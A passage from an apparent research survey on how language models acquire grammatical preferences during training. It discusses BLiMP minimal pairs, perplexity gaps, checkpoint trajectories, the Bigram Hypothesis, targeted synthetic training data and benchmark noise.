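|---|---|---|
| Valid, using word combinations available in training | Yes | Yes |
| Valid, including combinations absent from training | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong combinations of words | Yes | No |
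| Scrambled word order | No | Yes |

At first, all three kinds of grammatical string became more probable, including those with wrong combinations. In a separate test, the model began to produce grammatical strings within about 100 steps. Later, the valid strings suddenly became even more probable, and those with wrong combinations became much less probable. For the most part, the scrambled strings were never probable, and late in training their probability fell sharply again.

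The preference for grammatical order and the preference for sensible combinations appeared at different times, so a BLiMP pair whose sentences differ in both respects would mix the two into one curve. It also helps to plot each kind of sentence separately. When the model learned the type constraints, valid combinations became more likely and invalid ones less likely, which the gap alone would not have revealed. But a scrambled string breaks many rules at once, so these curves can't show when the model learned a single rule, as a minimal pair might.

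### Differences inside the model

The Syntactic Sensitivity Index doesn't use probabilities at all. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, calculate it from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a sentence. For each BLiMP pair, they average the activations in one layer over the words of each sentence, standardise their length, and subtract the ungrammatical result from the grammatical one. The index compares the directions of these differences:

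$$\text{SSI}=\text{similarity within a phenomenon}-\text{similarity to other phenomena}$$

It is high if, for example, all agreement errors change the activations in the same way and other errors change them differently. The researchers extended the idea to single neurons by looking for ones that respond consistently to one phenomenon.

The index was measured in GPT-2 and Pythia models at successive checkpoints, each trained on roughly twice as much text as the last, up to 2,048 million tokens. It stayed near zero for the first 2 million tokens and then rose gradually. The closer a checkpoint's index was to its final value, the closer its accuracies tended to be to theirs. However, unlike the gap's sign, the index doesn't show which sentence a model prefers. A model that consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentences could also have a high index, so the index can't show when a wrong preference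 sets in.

Duan and colleagues also report a critical period, during which two GPT-2 models with different seeds developed differently before converging after about 16 million tokens. This would be much earlier than the phase Manna and colleagues propose, which spans roughly 164 to 229 million tokens if every training step used a full batch. Duan and colleagues' evidence is also inconsistent, because they describe the difference between the seeds as large early on and then shrinking, but report a larger average for the late phase (0.19) than for the early one (−0.02).

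Even after their layers had become similar, the two models shared only about 1.5% of their most sensitive neurons on average. A researcher therefore can't expect a neuron from one training run to signal the same grammatical change in another, but can compare the gap across runs without matching neurons.

To test whether the sensitive neurons matter, Duan and colleagues switched them off in a trained GPT-2. The perplexity of grammatical sentences rose by an average of 631, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. They conclude that the neurons are necessary for accurate syntactic predictions. But switching them off could have damaged the model's predictions in general, which would also raise perplexity on grammatical sentences. A smaller gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would be better evidence of damage to grammar.

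## In what order is grammar learned, and why do some preferences start out wrong?

Most studies of how language models learn grammar report forced-choice accuracy at successive checkpoints, not the perplexity gap. They are therefore useful mainly for checking how the gap changes during training, and any disagreement between the two needs an explanation.

In these studies, the same parts of grammar are mostly easy or hard for different models. The models' preferences first follow word frequency, then short word sequences, and only later the rest of the sentence. This order explains many early errors, but researchers know much less about why some of them last.

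### Different models, similar order

In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) trained four copies of a 4-layer GPT-2 from different random starting points, along with a 12-layer GPT-2 and two sizes of another transformer. At each checkpoint they measured accuracy on all 67 BLiMP paradigms, then correlated one model's 67 scores with another's. A high correlation means the two models tend to score high and low on the same paradigms.

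Before training, the correlation between the copies was zero. After 10,000 steps it was already high, although the models still predicted text poorly, and it stayed high. The two sizes of GPT-2 correlated above 0.9 at equal perplexity. Changing the training text made more difference than changing the random seed, but the difference shrank as training went on. The small model most resembled a given checkpoint of the larger one when their average accuracies were about equal. Choshen and colleagues therefore describe learning as roughly one-dimensional, meaning a model's average score predicts which paradigms it has learned.

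These models are small and old, but Graichen and colleagues found something similar in the BLiMP scores of many fully trained transformers. Differences in overall BLiMP performance accounted for most of the variation between models within a phenomenon, and the models ranked in much the same order on every phenomenon.

Some of this agreement may come from the test sentences. Choshen and colleagues also tested a unigram model, which uses only the overall frequency of each word. It scored 100% on seven paradigms, 98.1% on another and 0% on eight. Any two models that favour common words will score very high or very low on the same paradigms, which raises the correlation between them even if neither has learned any grammar. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the neural models resembled each other most when their average accuracies matched, and their resemblance to 5-gram models didn't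 follow this pattern.

The paradigms that Choshen and colleagues group under morphology, such as agreement, improved gradually and together, reaching a median accuracy of 85%, while those on the border between syntax and meaning levelled off near chance. The scores that Graichen and colleagues collected show a similar split. The median model scores below 75% on binding, quantifiers, islands, argument structure, negative polarity items, and control and raising, which they regard as phenomena where syntax interacts with meaning. Ellipsis is an exception, with several models matching or beating people, but BLiMP tests only one narrow kind. Results on the Romanian benchmark *BLiMP-RO* likewise show that binding and the movement of phrases out of clauses remain difficult for models with high overall accuracy.

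This order is harder to compare with the one in which children learn. Rossi, Formichi and colleagues (2025), in *Acquisition in Babies and Machines*, tested four Italian models on 8,900 sentences of 17 types that children master at different stages. They expected higher perplexity for the types that children learn later, and concluded that the smaller models only partly followed the children's order. But all the sentences were grammatical. A topicalised sentence may have a higher perplexity than a simple one because its words are harder to predict, even if the model has learned both structures equally well. Rossi and colleagues averaged over 100 versions of each structure, which reduces the effect of individual words but doesn't remove this difference. A matched ungrammatical sentence for each item would have provided a baseline.

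### Curves that fall

A similar order of difficulty doesn't mean that accuracy rises steadily. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, followed ten models through one pass over their training text. Four were small Llama models, with 3 or 11 million parameters, which they trained on 10 or 100 million tokens. The other six were Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. Bunzeck and Zarrieß plotted each model's accuracy on each paradigm at 19 checkpoints and sorted the 670 curves by shape:

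| Shape | What accuracy does | Llama models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Rises quickly, then levels off | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| S-shaped | Stays flat, rises quickly, then levels off | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| U-shaped | Dips, then recovers and improves | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| Stable | Barely changes | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Ill-behaved | Declines or keeps fluctuating | 27.2% | 22.4% |

The Pythia column combines model sizes whose results differ widely. Almost half of the smallest model's curves were S-shaped, and none followed a power law. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, more than half of the curves followed a power law and none were S-shaped, but 15–20% were still ill-behaved.

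Bunzeck and Zarrieß assigned the shapes by eye with the help of fitted curves, so the sorting was partly a matter of judgement. The labels also don't depend on how high the accuracy is. A paradigm that stayed at 5% throughout would count as stable, which Bunzeck and Zarrieß class as well-behaved. As with other jumps in accuracy, an S-shaped curve doesn't prove sudden learning.

Some curves stayed well below 50%, mostly in the smaller models and only occasionally in the larger ones, for example in paradigms on quantifiers and filler–gap sentences. Other curves within a single phenomenon nearly mirrored each other, with accuracy rising on one paradigm as it fell on another. Filler–gap sentences probably show why. *Nina has learned who most men sound like* needs *who*, but sentences in related paradigms need *that*. If a model increasingly favours *that* after verbs, its accuracy will fall on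 the first kind and rise on the second, and the average may hardly move. Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that the stability of BLiMP scores is often illusory.

Accuracy can also keep falling late in training. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports curves for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 10 billion tokens. One paradigm contrasts sentences like *It's herself who Karen criticised* with ungrammatical ones like *It's herself who criticised Karen*. The model's accuracy on it rose at first, then gradually fell to well below chance. In Manna and colleagues' OPT model, the preference in this paradigm was wrong throughout training. Their finding that no preference turned from right to wrong may therefore not hold for other models or longer training.

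Accuracy on the same paradigm can rise in one model and fall in another. Choshen and colleagues found that accuracy on pairs like *Tara thinks that she/herself sounded like Wayne* started high and then fell. They point out that always preferring *she* to *herself* gives a perfect score, so a model could do worse as it stops relying on such simple cues. But Bunzeck and Zarrieß found almost perfect, stable accuracy on the same paradigm, and the OPT model had the right preference throughout. On a paradigm about *only* and *ever*, accuracy fell in Bunzeck and Zarrieß's results, whereas the OPT model corrected its preference late in training. The overall order of difficulty is therefore more reproducible than the curve for any one paradigm.

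### First the commoner verb, then the nearest noun

Subject–verb agreement shows most clearly what an average can hide. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) used PolyPythia, a collection of Pythia models with ten random seeds for each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters and many checkpoints from the start of training. They tested simple sentences such as *The athlete knows* and sentences with another noun before the verb, such as *The athlete near the bikes knows*. They compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb after the same opening words, then plotted accuracy separately for every combination of singular and plural nouns.

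Average accuracy changed little until somewhere between steps 256 and 512, and in some cases it fell, but the separate curves changed a great deal during that time. At first, the models almost always gave *is* a higher probability than *are*, so their accuracy was high for singular subjects and very low for plural ones. *Is* appears 2.5 times as often as *are* in the training text. The models preferred the plural form of the other 15 verbs because it is more common. *Know*, for example, is 12 times as common as *knows*. The preference was much smaller for *stimulate*, which is only about twice as common as *stimulates*.

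Next, the models began to match the verb to the noun just before it. For *is* and *are*, this happened between about steps 128 and 512. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects in simple sentences and for plural subjects followed by another plural noun. It fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. It stayed low for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, where *is* is both the more common verb and the one that matches the nearest noun. After that, accuracy improved in every condition until the end of training.

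An idealised version shows how the average can miss the change from one stage to the next:

| Sentence opening | Correct verb | Always choosing *is* | Matching the nearest noun | Matching the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The athlete near the bike* | *is* | Right | Right | Right |
| *The athlete near the bikes* | *is* | Right | Wrong | Right |
| *The athletes near the bike* | *are* | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
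| *The athletes near the bikes* | *are* | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Between the first two stages, the model's choice changes in half of the conditions, but accuracy stays at 50%. The mean gap might not show the change either. If a model used only word frequency, *is* would have an advantage of log 2.5, or 0.92, in total log-probability. The gap would be +0.92 for singular subjects and −0.92 for plural ones, averaging zero. The average would also be zero if the model matched the verb to the nearest noun and its preference for each verb form were equally strong. Plotting the gap separately for the four conditions would show the change.

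The stages came later for verbs whose singular form takes two tokens, such as *admires*. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that this is because the noun is two tokens back when the model predicts the second piece of *admires*, so the previous token alone isn't enough.

A per-token score can also obscure learning on these verbs. When Michaelov and Arnett averaged the log-probabilities of the verb's tokens, the two-token singular form always scored higher than the plural after the early stages of training, whatever the subject was. The log-perplexity gap averages over the whole sentence, which reduces this bias, but researchers tracking agreement should still analyse such verbs separately.

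The ten seeds make it unlikely that the stages are an accident of one training run. Results still varied somewhat, especially among the smaller models, and for a few verbs the initial preference briefly reversed around step 512. The study, which Michaelov and Arnett describe as exploratory, covers only English agreement and one kind of intervening phrase.

### From word counts to longer contexts

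Other evidence suggests that these stages aren't limited to agreement. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of transformer, Mamba and RWKV models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level predictions: a word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the context. As training continued, the predictions came to follow n-gram probabilities for longer and longer sequences.

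Many minimal pairs depend on the uncommon cases in which nearby words aren't enough, so the small remainder that the 98% leaves unexplained could still include much of what separates a grammatical sentence from its partner.

Choshen and colleagues looked for similar stages in BLiMP accuracy by correlating a small GPT-2's scores with those of simpler models. The correlation with the unigram model was strong at first but dropped quickly. Early on, GPT-2 most resembled two variants of itself that ignored word order, one of them limited to the last five words. Later, it resembled n-gram models more, and bigram models most of all. These correlations peaked early and then declined.

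A bag-of-words model considers which words have appeared, however far back, but not their order, so the sequence doesn't progress strictly from one-word to two-word to three-word statistics. The two altered models were also neural networks trained in the same way as GPT-2, so some of the early resemblance may come from what such networks have in common.

### The Bigram Hypothesis

Manna and colleagues use the bigram stage to explain why their OPT model preferred the ungrammatical sentences in so many paradigms. According to their Bigram Hypothesis, the model's predictions at this stage depend approximately on only the previous token:

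$$p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\approx p(w_i\mid w_{i-1})$$

If common two-word sequences strongly favour the ungrammatical sentences, the model develops the wrong preference. Evidence for the right preference depends on words further apart, so it affects the model later and more weakly. The hypothesis is that by then the error has become part of how the model organises language, and undoing it takes many more training steps.

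To assess this, Manna and colleagues went through the paradigms one by one and judged which sentences the bigrams favoured:

| | Wrong preference throughout | Correct preference throughout |
|---|---|---|
| All paradigms | 24 | 34 |
| Set aside because the sentences barely separated | 5 | 4 |
| Set aside because of poorly controlled sentences | 5 | 0 |
| Usable | 14 | 30 |
| Consistent with the hypothesis | 12 | 30 |

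In one of the 12 consistent cases with a wrong preference, the familiar sequence *had ever* favours the ungrammatical sentence, as *should ever* did for the 5-gram model. In another, the grammatical sentence has *who* or *what* after a verb and the ungrammatical one has *that*, which is about ten times as common there. The same bias towards *that* produces a correct preference in a related paradigm where *that* is grammatical. Because the bias explains both results, it is good evidence that word sequences influence the preferences.

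The two exceptions concern reflexive pronouns such as *himself*. In one, the model preferred ungrammatical sentences with reflexives to grammatical ones with ordinary pronouns, even though ordinary pronouns are far more common. In the other, the model seemed to match the reflexive to the subject of the main clause instead of the nearer subject. A model relying on adjacent words couldn't make this long-distance error.

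The agreement in 42 of 44 usable paradigms is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it rests on qualitative judgements by researchers who already knew which way the model's preferences had gone. A sentence contains many bigrams, so someone looking for an explanation can choose one that fits. Some explanations also use longer sequences. One of the 12 relies on three-word sequences and has question marks beside it in the paper, and two of the 30 rely on sequences of three or four words. The researchers also decided which paradigms were too flawed to include, and as noted earlier, they applied that standard unevenly.

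Manna and colleagues planned a stricter test. They would train a bigram model on the same 100 million words as the OPT model and require it to predict the direction of OPT's preference in every usable paradigm. They had apparently not published the results by early December 2026. *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM* (Păpușoi and Nisioi, 2025) had already evaluated n-gram models on BLiMP, so the method is practical, but it doesn't test whether bigrams predict OPT's preferences during training.

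### Does an early error make a model stuck?

The Bigram Hypothesis claims that bigrams determine the direction of early preferences, and that a strong early error then becomes hard to reverse. The survey of paradigms provides evidence mainly for or against the first claim. Testing the second would require comparing errors that lasted with errors that the model corrected. The OPT model corrected its preference in nine paradigms, but Manna and colleagues didn't include them in their survey. If bigrams were just as misleading in those nine, something else must explain why the model recovered.

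Results from other models show that an early error needn't last. Choshen and colleagues found three paradigms on which both the unigram model and the earliest GPT-2 checkpoints scored 0%, but GPT-2's accuracy later rose. The PolyPythia models lost two wrong preferences in succession, first for the more common verb and then for the verb that matched the nearest noun. The second is the kind of error that the Bigram Hypothesis describes. Manna and colleagues similarly cite local agreement with a misleading noun to explain one of the paradigms where OPT's preference stayed wrong.

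The training text may contain more evidence against some errors than others. Simple sentences with plural subjects are common, and each one counts against always choosing *is*. Questions such as *Had Bruce ever …?* are much rarer, so a wrong preference could last because the model has seen too few counterexamples. In that case, the early stage of training would play no special role.

The OPT run covered at most about 1 billion tokens, so it may also have been too short to show whether a preference was stuck or just slow to change. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step and reach the same total at around step 480, close to the end of the nearest-noun stage. The comparison is rough because OPT made about 64 times as many updates on that amount of text and trained repeatedly on a much smaller corpus.

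Manna and colleagues suggest that some of the irregular curves reported by Bunzeck and Zarrieß could show models recovering from early errors. That is plausible for U-shaped curves, but it doesn't explain why accuracy sometimes falls late in training.

Bigram information remains important in fully trained models. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found that models with up to 1 billion parameters contain small parts that make bigram predictions. These parts were critical to the models' performance even when they contained less than 0.2% of the parameters. Later learning seems to add to bigram predictions rather than replace them. This could explain why a misleading sequence still narrows the gap in a model that gets the pair right, but it doesn't show that the model can't overcome the sequence.

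The gap for each sentence pair would allow a finer test than the direction of a paradigm's average. A researcher could calculate each pair's gap under a bigram model trained on the same text, then compare it with the neural model's gap at every checkpoint. If the hypothesis is right, the two gaps should correlate most strongly early in training. Within a paradigm, the neural model should also be slowest to correct its preference on the pairs with the most misleading bigrams. Even this result would fit a simpler explanation, that misleading bigrams are an obstacle at any stage. To find out whether the early stage matters in particular, researchers would have to change the training text at different times.

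### Form before meaning

BLiMP accuracy usually stops improving long before training ends, while models are still learning what some constructions mean. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tested this with nine English constructions. One item is *He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma*, which implies that helping Emma is harder than helping Lisa. A model passes if it gives a continuation stating this a higher probability than the same continuation with the names reversed. The majority of native speakers chose the intended continuation for 96.65% of 896 sampled items.

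Oba and Sugawara tracked the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 on this test and BLiMP during training. They used average log-probability per token for both, so accuracy on BLiMP is the share of pairs with a positive gap. BLiMP accuracy reached roughly 80% by around 50 billion tokens and then rose by only a point or two. Accuracy on the meanings of constructions began to improve at around 10 billion tokens and kept improving until the end of training.

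The models also went through stages on the meaning test, similar to those in agreement. Oba and Sugawara swapped the names in each item and asked about both participants. After *Gianna left Nancy with a receipt*, for example, a model might choose Gianna as both the giver and the receiver of the receipt. Such biases were small at first, when the models were mostly guessing. They grew as the models adopted simple strategies, then shrank as accuracy improved.

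Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, separately tested what models had learned about the form and the meaning of *let alone*, *much less*, *not to mention* and *never mind*. For form, they checked whether models had learned restrictions such as the one that rules out *I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one*. For meaning, they used sentences such as *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one*, followed by a statement that lifting the tiny rock is either easier or harder than lifting the huge one.

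A model could favour *easier* just because huge rocks are heavier. Scivetti and colleagues therefore calculated

$$\Delta=\log P(\text{easier statement}\mid\text{first sentence})-\log P(\text{harder statement}\mid\text{first sentence})$$

once with *let alone* in the first sentence and once with *or*. The model passed only if the difference was larger with *let alone*, so its general knowledge about rocks wasn't enough. They also balanced the items so that *easier* wasn't always the right answer.

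In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on form and on BLiMP levelled off well before accuracy on meaning rose above chance. Of the 36 models tested, even very small ones did well on form. But models with fewer than about 400 million parameters were generally at or below chance on meaning, as were all the models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters.

Improvements in meaning from one checkpoint to the next had almost no correlation with improvements in form or on BLiMP, but a moderate correlation (0.48) with improvements on a test of physical relations. Scivetti and colleagues found no evidence that form and meaning develop together. However, the correlation could also be close to zero if a model has to learn the form before the meaning, because the form score would have stopped changing by the time the meaning score began to rise.

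The two studies also don't show that meaning is always harder than syntax, because the meaning tests require a model to connect two sentences, whereas most BLiMP pairs contain a short sentence with one error. Nor does accuracy levelling off at about 80% mean that the models have mastered syntax. Some of the remaining errors come from flawed test sentences, but others come from grammar the models still haven't learned. Since both studies report accuracy, the BLiMP gap may have kept changing after the scores levelled off, with correct preferences growing stronger in some paradigms and wrong ones growing stronger in others.

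## Can a wrong preference be corrected, and is the signal steady enough to act on?

If the gap stays negative throughout training, the model may be unable to learn the rule, or its training text may contain too few examples of it. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia tested the second explanation. They trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 100 million tokens of web text for 20 passes, and it scored below 50% on nine BLiMP paradigms. For each paradigm, they then trained a new model from scratch on the same amount of text, but replaced 1% of it with synthetic text containing the construction that the paradigm tests.

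A larger language model wrote this text from a template of the construction, a genre and a few required words. Because each example was a single sentence in a longer document, the million synthetic tokens contained only about 3,000 examples. A control model received synthetic text that targeted no construction. The table shows accuracy in percent and identifies each paradigm by a grammatical sentence of the kind it tests:

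| Construction | No synthetic text | Untargeted text | 0.01% targeted | 0.1% targeted | 1% targeted | Eight models given other constructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Only the men who Ann likes ever smile.* | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 | 26.1–45.4 |
| *Each book is there disturbing Margaret.* | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 | 6.5–21.8 |
| *Nina knows who the man that lives here admires.* | 23.8 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 23.3–33.3 |
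| *Should Monica ever grin?* | 30.8 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 19.2–38.3 |
| *It's herself who Karen criticised.* | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 28.1–50.8 |
| *Who does Ann's helping Bill annoy?* | 40.4 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 52.2 | 36.1–49.5 |
| *David would cure what snake?* | 45.3 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 63.2 | 36.2–55.9 |
| *Which books did Ann buy and Bill read?* | 46.5 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 42.1–56.2 |
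| *The women who know Mark admire themselves.* | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 44.9–51.9 |

With 1% targeted text, accuracy rose in eight of the nine paradigms. It ended clearly above chance in four of them, too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing in two, and below chance in the other two.

Renduchintala and Bhatia report no repeated runs, so some of the improvement could be luck. They also chose the nine worst paradigms from a single run, and some of those scores were probably low by chance and would have risen in a second run anyway. The eight models in the last column provide a rough check because they received examples of a different construction. In all eight paradigms that improved, the targeted model beat all ten others, so the examples almost certainly helped, but the size of the effect is less certain. On the *only* paradigm, the nine models with untargeted text or examples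 of other constructions averaged 32.3%, about 11 points above the original model. The targeted examples may therefore account for about 37 of the 48.5 points gained.

The smallest dose contained about 30 examples, each of which the model could train on 20 times. This raised accuracy on the *herself* paradigm from 37.2% to 72.3%, far above the range for other constructions. But accuracy rose with each increase in dose in only four paradigms. On the *only* paradigm, the scores for the two smaller doses fall within the range for other constructions, so neither is good evidence of an effect.

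On the last paradigm in the table, accuracy stayed just below 50% at every dose. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the misleading noun next to the verb, such as *Mark*, makes this paradigm especially hard. The original model scored 49% on it, so the model had no wrong preference to correct but failed to learn the contrast.

They also compare their small model with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which trained on at least 150,000 times as much text. Llama scored 49.6% on the *herself* paradigm, against 78.9% for the small model with targeted examples. This is good evidence that more ordinary text isn't always enough. But only the small model was trained on targeted examples of this construction, so the result doesn't show that it is better at grammar in general. The same examples might have helped Llama just as much, but the study didn't try them on larger models.

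### Was the model stuck?

These results suggest that the models can learn the constructions. They don't show whether a model can recover from a wrong preference, because the examples were in the training text from the start. The targeted models may never have developed the original model's preference.

The difference matters for Manna and colleagues' proposal to steer a model towards the right preferences early in training, before wrong ones become entrenched. They suggest this could make training more efficient but haven't tested it. If late examples work as well as early ones, developers can wait until a problem appears and then correct it.

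A direct test would train three copies of a model from the same starting point. One would receive the examples before the wrong preference forms, another would receive the same examples afterwards, and the third would receive untargeted synthetic text at the later time. The learning rate should stay constant, because otherwise the later examples would change the model by a different amount. The test should also measure each copy the same number of training steps after its last example, because a model may partly forget what it learned.

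Even then, a difference between early and late examples might reflect how easily the model learns anything at those times. The experiment therefore needs a second construction on which the model has no preference when the late examples begin. If late examples raised the gap by 0.5 on this neutral construction but by only 0.1 on the one with the wrong preference, while early examples raised both by 0.5, that would be evidence that the wrong preference itself resists correction. The gap suits this experiment better than accuracy because it would show a partial recovery, such as a change from −0.8 to −0.2. The experiment would need several random seeds to separate such effects from chance.

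### A rule or a template?

The templates used to generate the synthetic text closely match the grammatical sentences in the test. For example, the template for *Should Monica ever grin?* was an auxiliary verb, a subject, *ever* and a verb phrase. A model could improve its test score by assigning this sequence a higher probability, without learning why *ever* can appear in questions. The synthetic text used a wide vocabulary, so the models probably did more than memorise particular sentences, but they may have learned only the pattern.

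Renduchintala and Bhatia's full results contain some evidence of this. BLiMP has four related paradigms on choosing between *who* or *what* and *that*. The question word is correct when the clause has an empty place for it, and *that* is correct when the clause is complete. In the long-distance versions, a relative clause comes in between. The targeted text contained only long-distance sentences with a question word:

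| Paradigm | No synthetic text | With targeted text |
|---|---|---|
| Question word correct, long distance | 23.8% | 41.2% |
| Question word correct, short distance | 52.2% | 51.9% |
| *That* correct, long distance | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| *That* correct, short distance | 95.0% | 94.0% |

The improvement didn't carry over to the shorter sentences, although the same rule applies to them. Accuracy also fell on long-distance sentences where *that* is correct, to the lowest score of any of the 11 models. Part of the gain therefore seems to be a general shift towards question words. Average accuracy across the two long-distance paradigms rose only from 60.7% to 66.8%.

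*Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) reports a more direct test of such constructions. The researchers added examples of one construction to a network's training text and tested the network on others. If the network represents what the constructions have in common, learning one should help with the rest. Each test item had eight versions, which varied in whether the sentence contained a question word or similar phrase, an empty place for it, and an island that should block the connection between the two. A model that had only learned to assign *who* a higher probability would fail on some of these versions.

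*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) says such training experiments suggest little generalisation. It also cites evidence that models struggle to learn two rarer constructions from small corpora unless researchers add enough examples. But by changing values inside models, the paper found structure that filler-gap constructions share. Models may therefore connect constructions internally even when extra training on one doesn't noticeably improve performance on another.

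### Training on the difference itself

Instead of adding examples, a researcher can train the model to prefer grammatical sentences. Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, did this with an LSTM. They took sentences from its Wikipedia training text and made ungrammatical copies by changing a verb or a reflexive pronoun from singular to plural or the reverse. They then added a penalty, called a margin loss, to the usual loss for predicting text:

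$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max\left(0,\ \delta-\left[\log P(g)-\log P(u)\right]\right)$$

The expression in square brackets is the total log-probability difference. With δ = 10, the value that worked best, a pair with a difference of 4 receives a penalty of 6. The penalty disappears once the difference reaches 10, which makes the grammatical sentence about 22,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. In a second version, the margin applied only to the probabilities of the correct and incorrect word. These are averages over five seeds:

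| Test | Ordinary training | Sentence margin | Word margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 92.6% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Agreement in a long coordinated phrase | 82.2% | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Agreement across a clause such as *that the guards like* | 84.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Reflexive pronoun across such a clause | 74.9% | 72.8% | 73.9% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 49.5 | 56.4 | 50.4 |

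The word margin nearly solved several kinds of agreement with little increase in perplexity, while the sentence margin made general prediction noticeably worse. Neither margin helped with reflexive pronouns across a clause, even though the training included wrong reflexives.

Noji and Takamura also checked whether the model had just memorised corrections. They removed the ungrammatical copies for every verb in the test in one experiment, and for one sentence structure at a time in another. Accuracy mostly stayed well above that of ordinary training. On long coordinated phrases it fell from 99% to about 90%, but nearly all of this loss came from pairs containing *like* or *likes*. Without those pairs, it fell from 99.2% to 98.0%. The corrections carried over to other verbs and structures, which is better evidence of a general rule than improvement on the trained patterns alone.

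They concede that a model can be expected to do better on a task after direct training on it. The gap is normally informative because the model is trained only to predict text, so any preference for grammatical sentences must come from what it learned in order to predict. Once a margin loss rewards the preference itself, a positive gap no longer shows that predicting text was enough to learn the contrast. The size of the gap also becomes less informative, since a log-perplexity gap of about 1 between two ten-token sentences may only reflect the researcher's decision to set the margin δ to 10.

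Such training can still help developers who want a reliable agreement checker. But to find out what the model has learned, they need to test it on contrasts that the loss didn't cover. The same problem arises more mildly when developers choose training text to raise scores on particular paradigms, because those scores then overstate the model's knowledge of grammar.

### How much scores change between checkpoints

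Before correcting an apparent error, a developer needs to know whether it would still be there at the next checkpoint. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this for BLiMP in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They studied a short warm-up in which a model trains on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before training on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had attributed the warm-up's benefits to a head start on grammar.

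Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models with and without the warm-up, using three sizes from 500 million to 3 billion parameters and four mixtures of training text. This gave 12 comparisons, each with a score every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000. The table shows how much the warm-up changed BLiMP accuracy in four of them, in percentage points:

| Text mixture and model size | Last checkpoint | Average of last six | Checkpoints favouring the warm-up |
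|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 500 million | +2.93 | −0.28 | 2 of 6 |
| Marin, 500 million | −1.07 | +0.26 | 3 of 6 |
| OLMo3, 1 billion | +1.31 | +4.10 | 6 of 6 |
| OLMo3, 3 billion | −1.96 | +0.05 | 2 of 6 |

The sign reversed in six of the 12 comparisons, and in five or six when the researchers started the average at other points between steps 2,000 and 7,000. None of the 12 reversed on the average of ten general benchmarks. A researcher who tested only the last checkpoint of the smallest SmolLM3 model would have reported a gain of almost three points in grammar that most earlier checkpoints contradict.

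The simplest remedy is to average over several checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that this also helped with general benchmarks. Averaging the final checkpoints raised the share of correct decisions between training texts from 68.9% to 71.3%, judged by the average of 30 tasks. The window should be short during a period of rapid learning, because a long average would blur the change the researcher wants to date.

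Averaging can't remove differences between training runs. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, changing either the random starting values or the order of the text. Benchmarks that varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between runs. Variation between checkpoints can therefore indicate how noisy a benchmark is without training more models, but checking whether an effect holds with a new seed still requires another run.

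Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one of their 3-billion-parameter comparisons with three seeds. Without the warm-up, the average BLiMP scores were 79.7%, 80.2% and 81.3%. The warm-up changed these scores by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points. If two training methods each had three runs that varied as much as the scores without the warm-up, their averages would have to differ by about 1.9 points to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level. Many reported improvements on BLiMP are smaller than that.

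Noise also differs between phenomena. The warm-up's effect had an average standard deviation between checkpoints of 5.7 points on quantifiers and negative polarity items, 1.5 on agreement and word forms, and 0.9 on the remaining syntax. This makes some of the side effects Renduchintala and Bhatia report look doubtful. One paradigm about *only* and *ever* rose from 55.1% to 97.1% when they added questions unrelated to either word, such as *David would cure what snake?* Instability is a likelier explanation for this rise than a benefit to related constructions, which is how they describe improvements on untargeted paradigms.

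Developers sometimes drop noisy tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly documented models, measured the noise in each benchmark over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. It removed some tests with two possible answers, such as the yes-or-no test BoolQ, because models tended to switch between favouring the more common answer and the less common one. A similar switch could affect a BLiMP paradigm in which the same word is always right. For someone studying grammar, reporting such a paradigm separately would be better than dropping it, since a wrong preference may be what they are looking for.

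### How steady is the gap?

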